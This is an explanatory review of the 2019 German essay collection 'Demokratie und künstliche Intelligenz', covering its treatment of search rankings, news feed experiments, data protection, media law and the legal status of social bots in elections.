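# Demokratie und künstliche Intelligenz (2019), edited by Sebastian Unger and Antje von Ungern-Sternberg

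## What is the book, and what does it mean by democracy and artificial intelligence?

*Demokratie und künstliche Intelligenz* ("Democracy and Artificial Intelligence", 2019) is a German-language collection of ten essays on what intelligent computer programs mean for democracy under the German constitution. Sebastian Unger and Antje von Ungern-Sternberg, both professors of public law, edited it for the Tübingen publisher Mohr Siebeck. The book keeps throughout to the perspective of public law, the branch of law that governs the state and its dealings with citizens. The first part covers how citizens form their political views, and the second covers the exercise of public authority, from tax assessment to autonomous weapons.

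### From the conference to the book

The book grew out of a conference that the two editors held at the University of Trier on 22 and 23 February 2018. The Fritz Thyssen Foundation, a research funder in Cologne, supported both the conference and the book. When the book appeared, Unger held a chair of public law, business law and tax law at the Ruhr University Bochum. Von Ungern-Sternberg directed the Institute for Digital Law in Trier. Her chair at the University of Trier covers public law, comparative law, law and religion, and public international law.

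Most of the ideas in the book date from 2018. Von Ungern-Sternberg finished the manuscript of her chapter, *Demokratische Meinungsbildung und künstliche Intelligenz* (2019), in October 2018 and, according to its footnotes, last checked her web sources in May 2019. She starts from the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election, both in 2016. The scandal over the data firm Cambridge Analytica broke about three weeks after the conference and is listed in the book's index.

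Set beside Universität Trier's *Tagungsprogramm* (2018), the conference programme, the table of contents shows some reshuffling.

| Part | Author | Chapter, in translation | On the 2018 programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Antje von Ungern-Sternberg | Democratic Opinion Formation and Artificial Intelligence | Welcome and introduction |
| 1 | Thomas Vesting | The Transformation of the Public Sphere by Artificial Intelligence | Same title |
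| 1 | Uwe Volkmann | The Manipulable Voter and the Ideal of the Autonomous Voting Decision | Nearly the same title, put as a question |
| 1 | Julian Krüper | Robots in the Agora: Constitutional Questions of Social Bots in the Digital Discourse Space of Modernity | Feigned Identities and Content, and Democratic Ideals of Attribution and Truth? |
| 1 | Anna-Bettina Kaiser and Ines Reiling | Opinion Filters through Social Media, and the Democratic Ideal of Plurality of Opinion? | Same title, Kaiser alone |
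| 2 | Sebastian Unger | Democratic Rule and Artificial Intelligence | Closing remarks and outlook |
| 2 | Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem | The Digital Transformation as a Challenge for the Legitimation of Legal Decisions | The End of Law? Possibility and Limits of Legal Control of Algorithmic Decision-Making |
| 2 | Nadja Braun Binder | Algorithmic Risk Management in Digitised Tax Procedures | Same title |
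| 2 | Albert Ingold | Governance of Algorithms: Control of Communication through "Content Curation" in Social Networks | Same title |
| 2 | Thomas Burri and Markus Christen | Ethics and International-Law Aspects of Autonomous Weapons and Security Systems | Democratic Implications of Semi- or Fully Autonomous Police and Military Robots, Burri alone |

Two speakers on the programme have no chapter in the book. Ulf Buermeyer had the first hour of the first day, on the technical basis and legal framework of using AI to influence political opinion. Christin Schäfer had the first hour of the second day, for an introduction to algorithmic decision-making. In the book, the two parts open instead with chapters by the editors, who are both public lawyers, though von Ungern-Sternberg was allotted only a quarter of an hour on the programme and Unger half an hour. As a result, the concept of AI in the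 first part comes from a lawyer's reading of a computer science textbook, and that reading, though careful, is meant to support a legal argument.

In their preface, Unger and von Ungern-Sternberg write that public lawyers had only begun to assess how intelligent computer systems affect democracy. They offer first answers to two questions: what the democratic principle requires of the use of such systems, and how the understanding of democracy must develop in light of technical progress. They also hope to contribute to the debate about the status of human beings in an age of AI. Mohr Siebeck's English summary of the book begins with the second question.

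Asking what democracy demands of machines is in some tension with asking how democracy must develop, because the first question presupposes a settled standard and the second allows that the standard may have to change. If every new technique of influence were a reason to revise the concept of democracy, we could no longer use it to condemn any of them. Von Ungern-Sternberg's chapter leans towards the settled standard. In her abstract, she argues that democracy and law are far from helpless, since electoral law, data protection, the basic rights of communication and media law already offer starting points, and legislators could add more.

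### Why the constitution protects more than the vote

Article 20 of Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law (*Grundgesetz*), declares the Federal Republic "a democratic and social federal state" and adds that "All state authority is derived from the people", in the wording of *Basic Rights*, a poster from the Federal Agency for Civic Education. The second statement is the core of what lawyers call the democratic principle. The people rarely exercise this authority directly. According to a guide to the German system in the collection of IFES, an international organisation that supports elections, elected representatives exercise it for them, and the Basic Law provides for referendums only on reorganising parts of the federal territory.

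Democratic legitimacy therefore depends almost entirely on elections and on how voters form their choices. Article 38 requires elections to be general, direct, free, equal and secret. A voter under threat is not free, and a voter who has been deceived for months may not be either, even if the ballot is secret. If state authority is legitimate because the people chose those who exercise it, the choice has to be their own, so German law also protects the public debate before the vote. Article 5 protects speech, access to information, the press and broadcasting. Article 21 gives political parties a part in forming the people's political will. The Federal Constitutional Court treats that part as a constitutional mandate, and the state has helped to fund it since 1994.

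Four days after the Trier conference ended, the same court decided a case that shows how far the protection reaches. In 2015 the Federal Ministry of Education and Research had published a press release on its website attacking the right-wing party Alternative for Germany, under the heading "Red Card for the AfD". The Federal Constitutional Court (2018) ruled for the party, holding that a government may explain its policies and answer criticism objectively but has no "right to counter-attack" in kind when its critics turn abusive. The ministry had wrongly used the weight of a public office to support one side in the contest between parties, even though nobody had interfered with a ballot. In a later case about statements by the Chancellor, the Federal Constitutional Court (2022) allowed the head of government broad discretion in matters such as the government's stability and foreign policy,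 but still required a plausible showing that constitutional interests were really at stake and made the interference necessary.

Both rulings restrain the state. Most of the programs in the book's first part belong to companies, parties or foreign governments, so a rule about ministers' press releases does not apply to them. Justifying rules for these programs takes a further step, which von Ungern-Sternberg states most plainly in a January 2020 essay, *Zwischen Freiheit und Regulierungsbedarf* ("Between Freedom and the Need for Regulation"). She argues that free opinion formation is a central good and that, contrary to what some who invoke freedom of expression claim, the state does not secure it merely by abstaining from rules. In her view, the democratic freedoms also need legislation to shape and actively protect them.

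Her best precedent is broadcasting, where the Constitutional Court has long required lawmakers to ensure that the range of existing opinions is expressed as broadly and completely as possible. German constitutional law therefore already includes a duty to organise public debate as well as a duty to leave it alone. But the court based the duty to organise debate on broadcasting's particular power, which lies in its reach, topicality and suggestive force. Anyone who wants to extend that duty to search engines and social networks has to show that they have comparable power over opinion, which is partly an empirical question.

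*Epistemische Grundlagen der Demokratie* (2026), a discussion paper from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, takes an even broader view. It argues that democratic self-government rests on a shared infrastructure of knowledge, which it traces through science, the media, the courts and parliament. On this view, disinformation is only the most prominent label for a larger problem, and a law against deceiving voters would protect only part of what self-government needs.

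### Four meanings of artificial intelligence

To define artificial intelligence, von Ungern-Sternberg turns to the field's standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (3rd ed., 2010). Russell and Norvig distinguish four things people may mean when they call a program intelligent: it acts like a human, it thinks like a human, it thinks rationally, or it acts rationally. She particularly wants a definition that fits ranking algorithms, which select and order what users see in a Google search or Facebook's news feed, and social bots, which run social media accounts while posing as humans.

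*Acting like a human* comes from a test proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing, in which a person puts questions to another person and to a computer. The computer passes if the questioner cannot tell which answers are its own. Von Ungern-Sternberg finds this of little use in many settings. Nobody wonders, for example, whether a computer is steering a self-driving car. The question does matter for social bots, because their makers design the tweets, posts and likes so that readers will take them for a person's. She therefore loosens the test so that it requires no formal questioning. A program passes if other people cannot distinguish its conduct from human conduct, if necessary after some interaction with it.

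She argues that *thinking like a human* can sensibly mean sharing some feature of human thought, most importantly learning. It cannot mean copying human thought completely, in her view, because science does not yet fully understand it. A learning program improves through training and experience, while an older kind of program follows fixed instructions. Learning let computers take on chess, speech and image recognition, and translation. One kind of learning program, the artificial neural network, also imitates the structure of the brain. Google and Facebook use learning systems to order search results and posts, so this meaning fits their ranking algorithms well.

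*Thinking rationally* equates intelligence with logic. A program can derive that Ms Weber is a citizen from the statements that all members of parliament are citizens and that she is a member of parliament. But somebody must first put the facts into logical notation, which is not how people communicate, and no set of axioms implies that a certain user will care about a certain post. Von Ungern-Sternberg sets this meaning aside for her purpose, without denying that it is useful elsewhere.

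That leaves *acting rationally*, or, as she also puts it, producing intelligent results. Russell and Norvig describe a rational agent as a program that operates autonomously, perceives its surroundings, persists over time, adapts to change and pursues goals. It acts to achieve the best outcome or, when the outcome is uncertain, the best expected one. Facebook, for example, cannot know what a user will find interesting or offensive, so its news feed algorithm finds patterns in data on past behaviour and builds a model that estimates probabilities. Suppose the model gives a user a 60 per cent chance of watching a cat video and a 30 per cent chance of reading an article on refugee policy. If the goal set by the platform is to hold the user's attention, and the two would hold it equally long, the algorithm puts the video on top. This ranking is rational in the textbook's sense, but that does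 not make it good for the user or for democracy.

She adopts this meaning because it is the broadest and, she thinks, the most common in public debate. She concedes that it is also the vaguest, since any program could be called intelligent if it solves a problem computers could not solve before. To make it more precise, she adds two traits typical of programs without a body: they process enormous quantities of data, and they learn.

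Her other example, the social bot, can be hard to fit under the broad definition. A crude bot may be just a script that "likes" every post by one candidate. It need not learn anything, and it hardly pursues goals in a changing environment. It is a problem for democracy because other users count it as a person. This is a good reason to keep *acting like a human* as part of the meaning of AI, and she does so, treating the imitation of human conduct and the capacity to learn as important aspects of AI alongside the broad definition. Strictly, then, she uses several related meanings of AI. That is defensible for a lawyer, because the two examples raise different legal problems. The bot deceives people about who is speaking, while the feed distorts what they get to see, and the legal half of her chapter follows that division.

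Von Ungern-Sternberg also uses the definition to exclude features of online debate that intelligent programs do not cause, such as its detachment from national borders, the ease of finding information, and the loss of inhibition that may come with anonymity.

### What has changed since 2018

*Rechtliche Herausforderungen künstlicher Intelligenz*, an address by Raue and von Ungern-Sternberg (2020) at a conference in Mainz that January, distinguished weak AI, which handles complex tasks within one specific field, from strong AI, which would equal human intelligence. They said that all existing AI was weak and that strong AI was science fiction. According to Allar's (2020) conference report of the same title, they expected this to remain so for the foreseeable future. Their description of weak AI fits one of their examples, a program that tells dogs from cats, but not a language model, which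 learns from vast quantities of text to produce text of its own. The same model can translate, write software and argue about pensions. Whatever one calls it, it is not confined to a single field, as weak AI was by definition.

Later German-language work has followed changes in the technology. *Generative KI und Demokratie* (2025), a study by the Austrian Academy of Sciences (ÖAW) for the Austrian parliament, dates the rapid spread of programs that generate text, images, video and sound to 2022 and mainly analyses their risks for political opinion formation. In his lecture *Künstliche Intelligenz und Demokratie* (2025), the political scientist Thorsten Thiel asked how society's adoption of machine learning and large language models will affect the form and stability of democratic systems. Rieger and Haim, in *Zwischen Brandherd und Feuerlöscher*, still draw on Russell and Norvig's textbook,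 now in its 2020 edition, to define AI as the machine performance of tasks that usually require human intelligence.

The 2019 volume's index lists only two pages for chatbots. Von Ungern-Sternberg's chapter describes voters who scroll through feeds and come across automated accounts, whereas a voter today can ask a language model which party's tax plan would suit her and then dispute the answer. Two of the chapter's distinctions fit this situation badly. In 2018, a program that passed for human in a political exchange was almost by definition deceiving somebody, but a chatbot that operates under its own name converses like a person without deceiving anyone about what it is. The chapter also distinguishes the press and broadcasters, who inform people with their own content, from information intermediaries such as search engines and social networks, which select and order other people's content.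 The chatbot's reply about the tax plan fits neither category, because neither a newsroom nor a third party wrote it.

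## How do search engines and news feeds shape political opinion, and what does the law require of them?

Von Ungern-Sternberg attributes the difference between newspapers and information intermediaries to how they make money. Google and Facebook charge their users nothing and earn their money from advertising. They earn more when people stay on the site longer and click, comment and share more, so they try to increase all of these. She argues in her 2020 essay that the companies have no interest of their own in whether the items they pass on are true, substantial or balanced.

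Private television also depends on advertising, so the business model is only part of the difference between traditional media and platforms, and the rest is legal. German journalists have to check a story's origin and truth before they publish it, and anyone about whom they make a factual claim can demand space to reply. All broadcasters have a duty of plurality, and public broadcasters must also be objective, impartial and balanced. In exchange for their duties, journalists may protect their sources and demand information from public authorities. When von Ungern-Sternberg wrote her chapter, a company that only sorted other people's content had none of these duties of care or plurality.

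### From advertising revenue to the filter bubble

Google and Facebook keep their ranking algorithms secret, but some of the criteria are known. A chapter in Unger and von Ungern-Sternberg's volume lists four groups of signals for Google's search results and five for Facebook's news feed, based on a 2017 study by Konrad Lischka and Christian Stöcker.

| Signals about | Google search | Facebook news feed |
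|---|---|---|
| The user | Location, language, search history, browsing, profile | Profile, time spent on posts, speed of return, likes, comments, shares, posts hidden or given priority |
| The user's tie to the sender | (none listed) | Friendships, past interactions |
| The item | Density of keywords, recency | Recency, format (text, photo or video) |
| Other users' behaviour | Links to the page, reactions to search results | Time spent on the post, speed of return, interactions |
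| Human evaluation | Quality of the pages and of their order | Also used |

The factors in the first two rows produce personalisation because they differ from one user to the next. An editor puts a story on the front page because she thinks it politically important, whereas a feed shows a critic of Angela Merkel's refugee policy more criticism of it. Signals from other users favour what the majority likes, which von Ungern-Sternberg treats in her chapter as a possible but only partial counterweight. In a later essay, she writes that strongly emotional and negative news appeals to more people than sober and positive news, and that the supply adjusts accordingly, which makes this counterweight less reassuring.

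If a feed keeps selecting what suits a user, the range of views she sees may shrink until she rarely encounters disagreement. The activist Eli Pariser named this the filter bubble in 2011. Von Ungern-Sternberg fears that it could lead both citizens and politicians to misjudge the public mood, and she adds that the public can no longer trace how information travels. She describes the bubble as a risk and says that the extent of personalisation still needs thorough study. She considers personalisation undeniable in Facebook's feed, but cites a study that gives reason for caution about assuming the same of Google.

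Two other chapters take up the same theme. One is by Anna-Bettina Kaiser and Ines Reiling, to whom she refers readers for figures on the move of news to the internet. The index lists its pages under the filter bubble, transparency duties and competition law. The index entries for the other, by Thomas Vesting, range from personality profiles to theories of a public made up of organised groups.

### How far do two people's search results differ?

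The study she cites, *2. Zwischenbericht Datenspende* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig 2018), covers Google's news portal in the five weeks before the federal election of September 2017. Six of Germany's state media authorities funded the project. Volunteers installed a browser plug-in that searched for the same 16 names (seven parties and nine leading politicians) at fixed times of day and sent the first page of results to the researchers. Because every browser ran the same search at the same time, personalisation could account for, at most, the differences between the lists.

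The differences between users were modest. Among 1,534 users, two people's lists of 20 news items differed on average in four or five items. For politicians' names, people logged in to a Google account got slightly more similar lists than other users did, although one might expect their lists to be more individual because Google knows more about them.

*What did you see?* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig 2018), the project's final report, lowered the estimate. On an adjusted dataset, two users' news lists differed in only 1.3 to 2.6 of 20 items for every name except the Greens. In Google's general search, which showed about nine results, one or two differed for politicians and two to four for parties. Many of the differing party results were pages of local branches. Once the researchers removed plainly regional links, the average difference fell from 3.1 to 1.0 for the Greens and from 3.6 to 1.8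 for the Christian Democrats, though it stayed above three for the Bavarian CSU. Language settings probably caused the strangest lists. A user in France who searched for the AfD received links to the Agence française de développement, and some searches for the CSU led to Colorado State University.

Krafft and colleagues read Pariser as saying that a dangerous filter bubble requires four conditions: individual selection, little overlap between groups, politically charged content with sharply different perspectives, and a lack of other sources. The search results largely did not meet the first two. This is good evidence against a bubble, but only in a narrow setting. The volunteers were not a representative sample, and the plug-in never clicked on a result. A bare party name also reveals little about the person searching. Someone who types a hostile question about the party may get a one-sided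 list without any personalisation. The researchers declined to extend the result to Facebook or YouTube, where they had no workable way to collect the data.

Uniform search results are also a problem, because if nearly everyone sees the same list, each choice Google makes reaches nearly everyone at once. At noon on 24 August 2017, for example, Google showed every data donor who searched for the AfD politician Alexander Gauland the same article from the website Correctiv as a top story. This influence is closer to a broadcaster's power than to a filter bubble, and the Constitutional Court based the duty of plurality on that kind of power.

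### What happens when researchers change the feed

Social media feeds vary far more between users, so they are a better test of von Ungern-Sternberg's fear. The first large experiments took place during the 2020 US election. Researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of ranked ones, and in another experiment showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources. Neither change measurably affected polarisation.

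Other researchers have since used browser extensions to rearrange feeds on users' own computers, without the platform's help. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues moved posts expressing partisan hostility and anti-democratic attitudes up or down in users' feeds on X. Moving the posts up increased affective polarisation, meaning dislike of the other political side, and moving them down reduced it. After ten days the effect was about two degrees on a 100-degree scale of warmth towards that side.

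Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether such effects last. They assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to the normal ranking or to one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. One alternative moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning and moved down insults and moral outrage. Another inserted items from 95 credible news sources of differing political outlook. Taken together, the five alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. The effect is small, 0.03 standard deviations, but the gap in the United States has grown by only 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades. News knowledge did not improve, and users reported slightly fewer good experiences. Time spent on Facebook and Reddit fell by a fraction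 of a minute a day, while time on X rose by about as much, so a less divisive ranking need not always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

Researchers designed the rankings in these experiments, but Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the ranking that X itself was using in the summer of 2023. They paid 4,965 American users to spend seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those moved to the ranked one shifted to the right on policy priorities, the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Of those who moved, 25 per cent considered the investigations unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one changed none of these views.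 Neither switch changed party loyalty or affective polarisation.

The asymmetry probably arose because the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and people do not unfollow accounts just because the ranking has changed. Gauthier and colleagues cannot rule out that users who had chosen the chronological feed differed in other ways too. Still, their result could explain the null findings at Meta, where the experiment switched off an algorithm for people who had long been exposed to it.

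Their data on content fit the filter bubble theory poorly. The ranked feed showed Democrats *more* conservative material than the chronological one did, 9.3 per cent of political posts instead of 5.4. But it also favoured like-minded activists in both camps, which partly supports the theory. It cut the share of posts from news organisations from 27 to 11 per cent. An algorithm can evidently shift opinion by tilting everyone's feed in the same direction, without isolating anyone from opposing views. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) shows with a mathematical model that personalised ranking for engagement could drive audiences apart, while the experiments suggest that the size of this effect depends on the platform and the year. All of these experiments come from the American two-party system, so their numbers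 should not be applied to Germany. For von Ungern-Sternberg's legal argument, though, the tilt matters more than the bubble, because it is the better reason to treat platforms as holding power over opinion.

### Data protection: did the user really agree?

The first of von Ungern-Sternberg's three legal routes is data protection law. Personalisation needs personal data, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires anyone who processes such data to have a legal basis. Platforms rely on the consent that users give when they sign up. She argues, mainly with regard to the profiling of voters for campaigns, that this consent is typically not voluntary because people can't use the platform without giving it. Without valid consent, the company would have to show that its contract with the user requires the processing, or that it has a legitimate interest that outweighs the user's. She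 thinks both will normally fail, particularly because the regulation gives data on political beliefs special protection.

In July 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union largely took the same position as her in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*. The case arose from an order by Germany's competition authority against Facebook's practice of combining data from its own network with data collected elsewhere. The court held that a contract justifies only processing that is objectively indispensable to it, and doubted that personalised content qualifies. Merely visiting a website can fall under the special protection for sensitive data if the visit reveals a person's politics. The judges were less strict than she is on consent. They held that Facebook's dominance does not by itself make consent invalid, but that users must be able to keep using the service if they refuse processing it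 does not need. Facebook may, if necessary, charge an appropriate fee for a version without that processing.

Data protection law can protect plurality of opinion only to a limited extent, because it secures each person's own decision, but plurality concerns the whole debate. If ten million people freely agree to a feed that shows them hardly any news, data protection law provides no grounds for objecting.

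### Platforms as public forums

Her second route starts from freedom of opinion and information. She argues that search engines, social networks and online forums where people exchange political views can count as public forums, which would give everyone a claim, protected by fundamental rights, to take part without discrimination. But fundamental rights primarily bind the state, and Facebook is a company with rights of its own. Private parties can still have similar duties under German law. In April 2018, in a case about a football fan banned from stadiums, the Federal Constitutional Court held that a private organiser who opens an event to the general public may not exclude individuals arbitrarily when the exclusion largely decides whether they can take part in social life.

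Courts and legislators have since turned to procedural requirements for platforms. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice allowed Facebook to ban more speech than the criminal law does, but required it to inform users about a deletion and give them a chance to respond. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 obliges platforms to give reasons when they remove or demote a user's post for breaking the law or their rules, to take fundamental rights into account, and to handle complaints. These rules help users whose posts are removed, but do little for users whose posts stay up and are shown to nobody by the ranking, because a right of access to the platform does not include a right to an audience.

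### Media law: the businesswoman, the FAZ and the taz

Media law, the third route, deals with ranking directly. In December 2019 the German states agreed on the rules that became sections 93 and 94 of the State Media Treaty, in force since November 2020. Section 93 requires intermediaries to disclose, in understandable language, the criteria by which they select and present content, the weight of each criterion, and how the algorithm works. Von Ungern-Sternberg expects this to let users and the public recognise distortions. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act now also requires online platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems (the programs that suggest or rank content) and why some count for more than others.

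Her hope may be too high. X had published source code a few months before the experiment of summer 2023, yet researchers still needed thousands of paid participants to measure how the ranking affected people's views. Krafft and colleagues likewise had to collect Google's results to learn how similar they were. A learned ranking is hard to judge from a list of the factors it uses. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which gives vetted researchers access to data held by very large platforms, may therefore do more to expose bias than any description of the algorithm.

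Section 94 forbids intermediaries to discriminate against journalistic content on whose visibility they have a particularly strong influence. A platform clearly breaks this rule if it takes a political side and deliberately ranks the other side's media lower. Von Ungern-Sternberg then imagines a conservative businesswoman whose feed shows reports from the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ), a conservative daily, ahead of those from the left-wing *taz*. The *taz* appears lower on this reader's screen, just as it would if the platform were deliberately disfavouring it, but the platform can answer that it merely follows the reader's interests and would show a left-wing teacher the *taz* first. Von Ungern-Sternberg thinks this answer probably suffices. She also thinks that platforms have some freedom to set rules of conduct, such as a ban on hate speech, and perhaps even to adopt a political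 orientation, as a forum for climate activists might.

Each of these exceptions is reasonable, but together they could leave little of the rule. A platform that ranks by predicted interest can defend almost any order as the reader's own preference, and one that declares a political line can defend an order that follows that line. Under the final text of section 94, a platform discriminates if it systematically departs from its published criteria without an objective reason, or if the criteria themselves systematically and unfairly hinder journalistic offerings. If the platform has announced that it ranks by predicted interest and does so consistently, the businesswoman's feed passes the first test. Whether it passes the second depends on what "unfairly" means. A ranking that favoured conservative papers for left-wing and right-wing readers alike would be more likely to be a breach, but the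 *taz* cannot see other people's feeds, and section 94 normally requires the disadvantaged publisher to complain. The media authorities may act on their own only in obvious cases.

### A right to change the ranking

Von Ungern-Sternberg would go further than the treaty and let users influence the ranking. If Facebook decided to show more posts from friends and fewer from news sites in the feed, or more video and less text, a user could object and keep the old mix.

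The Digital Services Act gives users some choice over how content is ranked. Platforms must describe any options they offer for changing the main parameters and, where several exist, let users switch between them at any time. Under Article 38, services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Their users can therefore refuse personalisation without leaving, which also partly answers the objection to forced consent. But users cannot choose their own mixture, because the company decides which options exist. The option it must provide may be only a chronological list.

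In the X experiment, people who turned the algorithm off kept their opinions and the accounts they had come to follow, which suggests that a right to opt out will do little to undo influence that has already taken place. Their feeds did contain more posts from both liberal and conservative news organisations, but that finding rests on only 599 participants.

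## May the law forbid social bots and other deception of voters?

Choosing a different ranking does not protect users from people who use the feed to deceive them. Von Ungern-Sternberg's main example is the social bot. *Social Bots* (Kind, Jetzke and colleagues, 2017), a study for the German parliament, describes its three parts: an account on a social network, an interface through which software can operate the account, and the software that decides what the account does. A social bot poses as a person and tries to influence opinion. A bot that openly posts weather warnings is not a social bot because it does neither, and a troll who posts provocations by hand is not one because no software runs the account.

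### How false profiles mislead

Simple bots react to a stimulus. For example, when the word "refugees" appears in a post, they repost a comment or add a picture from the internet. More complex bots are less active at night and comment on football results, so that their political posts look like an ordinary user's. Experts interviewed by Kind and colleagues said that simple bots dominated in 2017.

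Even a simple bot can mislead, because people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. If 500 bot accounts applaud a proposal, a reader may join the apparent majority or keep her doubts to herself. In *Social Bots*, an essay on the legal website Verfassungsblog, Gasser and Kraatz (2017) add that voters use their impression of public opinion to decide how to vote. For instance, someone who wrongly believes that a small party has no chance of entering parliament may vote for another party.

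Microtargeting, which fits messages to the profiles of particular voters, makes deception more precise. Von Ungern-Sternberg's January 2020 essay gives an example from Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The targets were groups who seemed likely to favour Hillary Clinton, such as migrant women from Latin America. Profiles that also appeared to belong to Latin American women sent them posts discrediting Clinton, to keep them from voting. Data on past behaviour helps a campaign predict which topics will work on such a group, the false profile makes the message seem trustworthy, and software can supply followers and approval. Outsiders rarely see the posts, so they are unlikely to expose the deception.

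She does not say how many women stayed at home as a result. The scheme did not need a bot, since one person with several fake accounts could have carried it out by hand.

### What election law already forbids

In her chapter, she asks whether special statutes already protect voters, whether a statutory ban on social bots would be constitutional, and when improper influence is grounds for challenging an election.

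The statutes offer voters little protection. The Federal Election Act prohibits campaigning at the polling station and publishing exit polls before voting ends. The Criminal Code punishes anyone who coerces or deceives voters, but the deception offence applies only if the voter is mistaken about what her ballot declares, or if she fails to vote or casts an invalid vote against her will (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Fragen zur unzulässigen Wahlbeeinflussung durch Private*, 2025). A false message that the election has moved to Monday could qualify, but a lie about a candidate does not, because it affects only the voter's reasons. The offence would probably not have covered the Latin American women either, since a woman who stays at home because false posts have put her off Clinton does so willingly.

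The leading case on challenges to an election comes from the state of Hesse. The Christian Democrats, who took power there after the election of February 1999, had paid for part of their campaign from secret funds. Hesse's constitution allows an election to be annulled if immoral acts influenced the result, and in 2001 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the scope of this provision. It held that parties, candidates and other private actors commit an electoral error only if they use coercion or pressure, or influence voters in a similarly serious way. There must also have been no adequate defence, for example through the courts or the police, and no adequate means of counteracting the influence in the election contest. Conduct that does not meet this test does not invalidate the election, even if it was unfair and illegal.

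Lies usually fail the second condition because rivals can answer them. Microtargeting makes that harder to assume, since Clinton's campaign could not rebut a post it never saw. This is a good reason to treat hidden deception as more serious than a lie on a poster. But a challenger would still have to show that the deception was about as grave as coercion, and people who read a false profile are free to disbelieve it. In *Social Bots*, a monograph on digital manipulation and constitutional law, Dürr (2024) applies the freedom of elections to manipulation only sparingly, where the manipulation leaves the individual almost no room to decide.

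Even a proven error rarely overturns an election. There must be a possibility, not wholly remote, that the error changed the distribution of seats. The reviewing body then has to try milder remedies, such as a recount, and weigh the error against the interest in keeping an elected parliament. It can annul the whole election only if the error was so grave that letting the parliament continue would seem intolerable. The electoral law on which von Ungern-Sternberg partly relies can therefore protect voters from bots only after the vote and in extreme cases.

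### Is there a right to deceive?

Protecting voters from deception before the vote would require a new rule. Some critics regard any such rule as a betrayal of free speech. They argue that freedom of opinion should, when in doubt, be read too broadly rather than too narrowly, and that it therefore includes a right to deceive.

Von Ungern-Sternberg replies that German law already forbids several kinds of deception. The ban on defamation protects the person defamed, the ban on false testimony protects the court's search for truth, and the ban on fake online reviews protects fair competition. The narrow offence of voter deception protects the proper conduct of the vote. She concludes that the law may also restrict people who deliberately use false reports and false identities to discredit an opponent or destabilise democracy. How far a ban should go, and whether it should bind the parties or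 the platforms, is in her view more a question of expediency, and a label might be enough.

Her argument works better for false identities than for false reports. Fake reviews and social bots both present supporters who do not exist, and an authority can establish this without judging the product or the candidate. To suppress a false report about crime, an official would have to rule on a disputed political fact, possibly during a campaign in which the official's own party is running.

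She would hold political bloggers with a certain reach to a special duty of care, so that they could not spread a politician's alleged words unchecked or leave out exonerating facts when they report on corruption allegations. This proposal runs into a related difficulty because, as she concedes, it helps only when a false statement concerns a person who takes action against it. No individual can sue over a false crime figure or an invented cost for a public building.

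Even a ban confined to false identities has to leave room for anonymity. The Federal Court of Justice held in 2009 that freedom of opinion also covers anonymous statements, in a case about *spickmich*, a website on which pupils graded their teachers. Both von Ungern-Sternberg's discussion of a ban and Julian Krüper's chapter on the constitutional questions of social bots cite the case. Von Ungern-Sternberg rejects a general duty to use real names as disproportionate. A lawmaker who wants to ban bots therefore has to explain why speaking under a false identity deserves less protection than speaking anonymously.

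Dürr gives the fullest answer. German courts examine a restriction of free speech in three steps: whether the right covers the conduct, whether the state interferes with it, and whether the interference is justified. Dürr argues that the right covers the use of social bots, even with false profiles. A program has no fundamental rights, but the person who sets it up to speak expresses an opinion in advance, and an invented profile is a form of anonymity. The right does not cover deliberately false statements of fact, and one could argue that it should not cover false profiles either, but Dürr considers the deception only at the third step, where it weakens the user's claim to protection.

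On Dürr's approach, lawmakers have to ask whether a milder rule would be enough before they ban bots. If bots fell outside free speech altogether, a ban would need little justification. He considers a labelling duty proportionate and advises against both a ban on automated communication and a real-name rule. He weighs the user's freedom against the principle of equal communicative opportunity, under which nobody should gain extra influence in public debate by inventing speakers.

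Gasser and Kraatz, by contrast, call for a ban. They argue that the political will which parties help to form under Article 21 must rise from the citizens to the state. A party that uses bots makes a message from its headquarters look like the opinion of many citizens. They conclude that the constitution already forbids parties to use bots, and that the state must also stop foreign intelligence services, companies and individuals from using them. Their essay appeared shortly after Alice Weidel, then on the AfD's executive board, said that her party would of course use social bots. The party soon tried to qualify her statement.

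Gasser and Kraatz distinguish hiding one's name from hiding where a message comes from. This lets them explain what is wrong with invented supporters without objecting to anonymity. But once a party labels a bot account as its own program, it no longer deceives voters about where the messages come from, so their argument supports requiring disclosure better than a complete ban.

All these positions depend on the assumption that voters have a will of their own to protect. In his chapter, Uwe Volkmann contrasts the manipulable voter with the ideal of the autonomous voting decision, and discusses Jean-Jacques Rousseau and the economist Joseph Schumpeter, among others. Schumpeter saw democracy as a competition between leaders for votes, and thought this competition largely produced the popular will. Someone who accepts this can still object to bots as an unfair method of competition, much like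 fake reviews, but not on the ground that they corrupt a will that existed before the campaign.

### Gallwitz: where are the bots?

Florian Gallwitz, a computer scientist at the Nuremberg Institute of Technology, thinks the debate is about something that does not exist. His doubts began in December 2018, when German media reported that bots had sent 28 per cent of the tweets about the UN migration pact. The figure came from an unpublished study by the company Botswatch, which would not name any of these bots. In *Stellungnahme zum Themenkomplex „Social Bots“*, a written statement, Gallwitz (2020) reports that he searched for social bots for more than a year, partly with the data journalist Michael Kreil. He asked researchers for examples, contacted suspected accounts and appealed to the public on Twitter, but found no account that matched the usual definition of a social bot.

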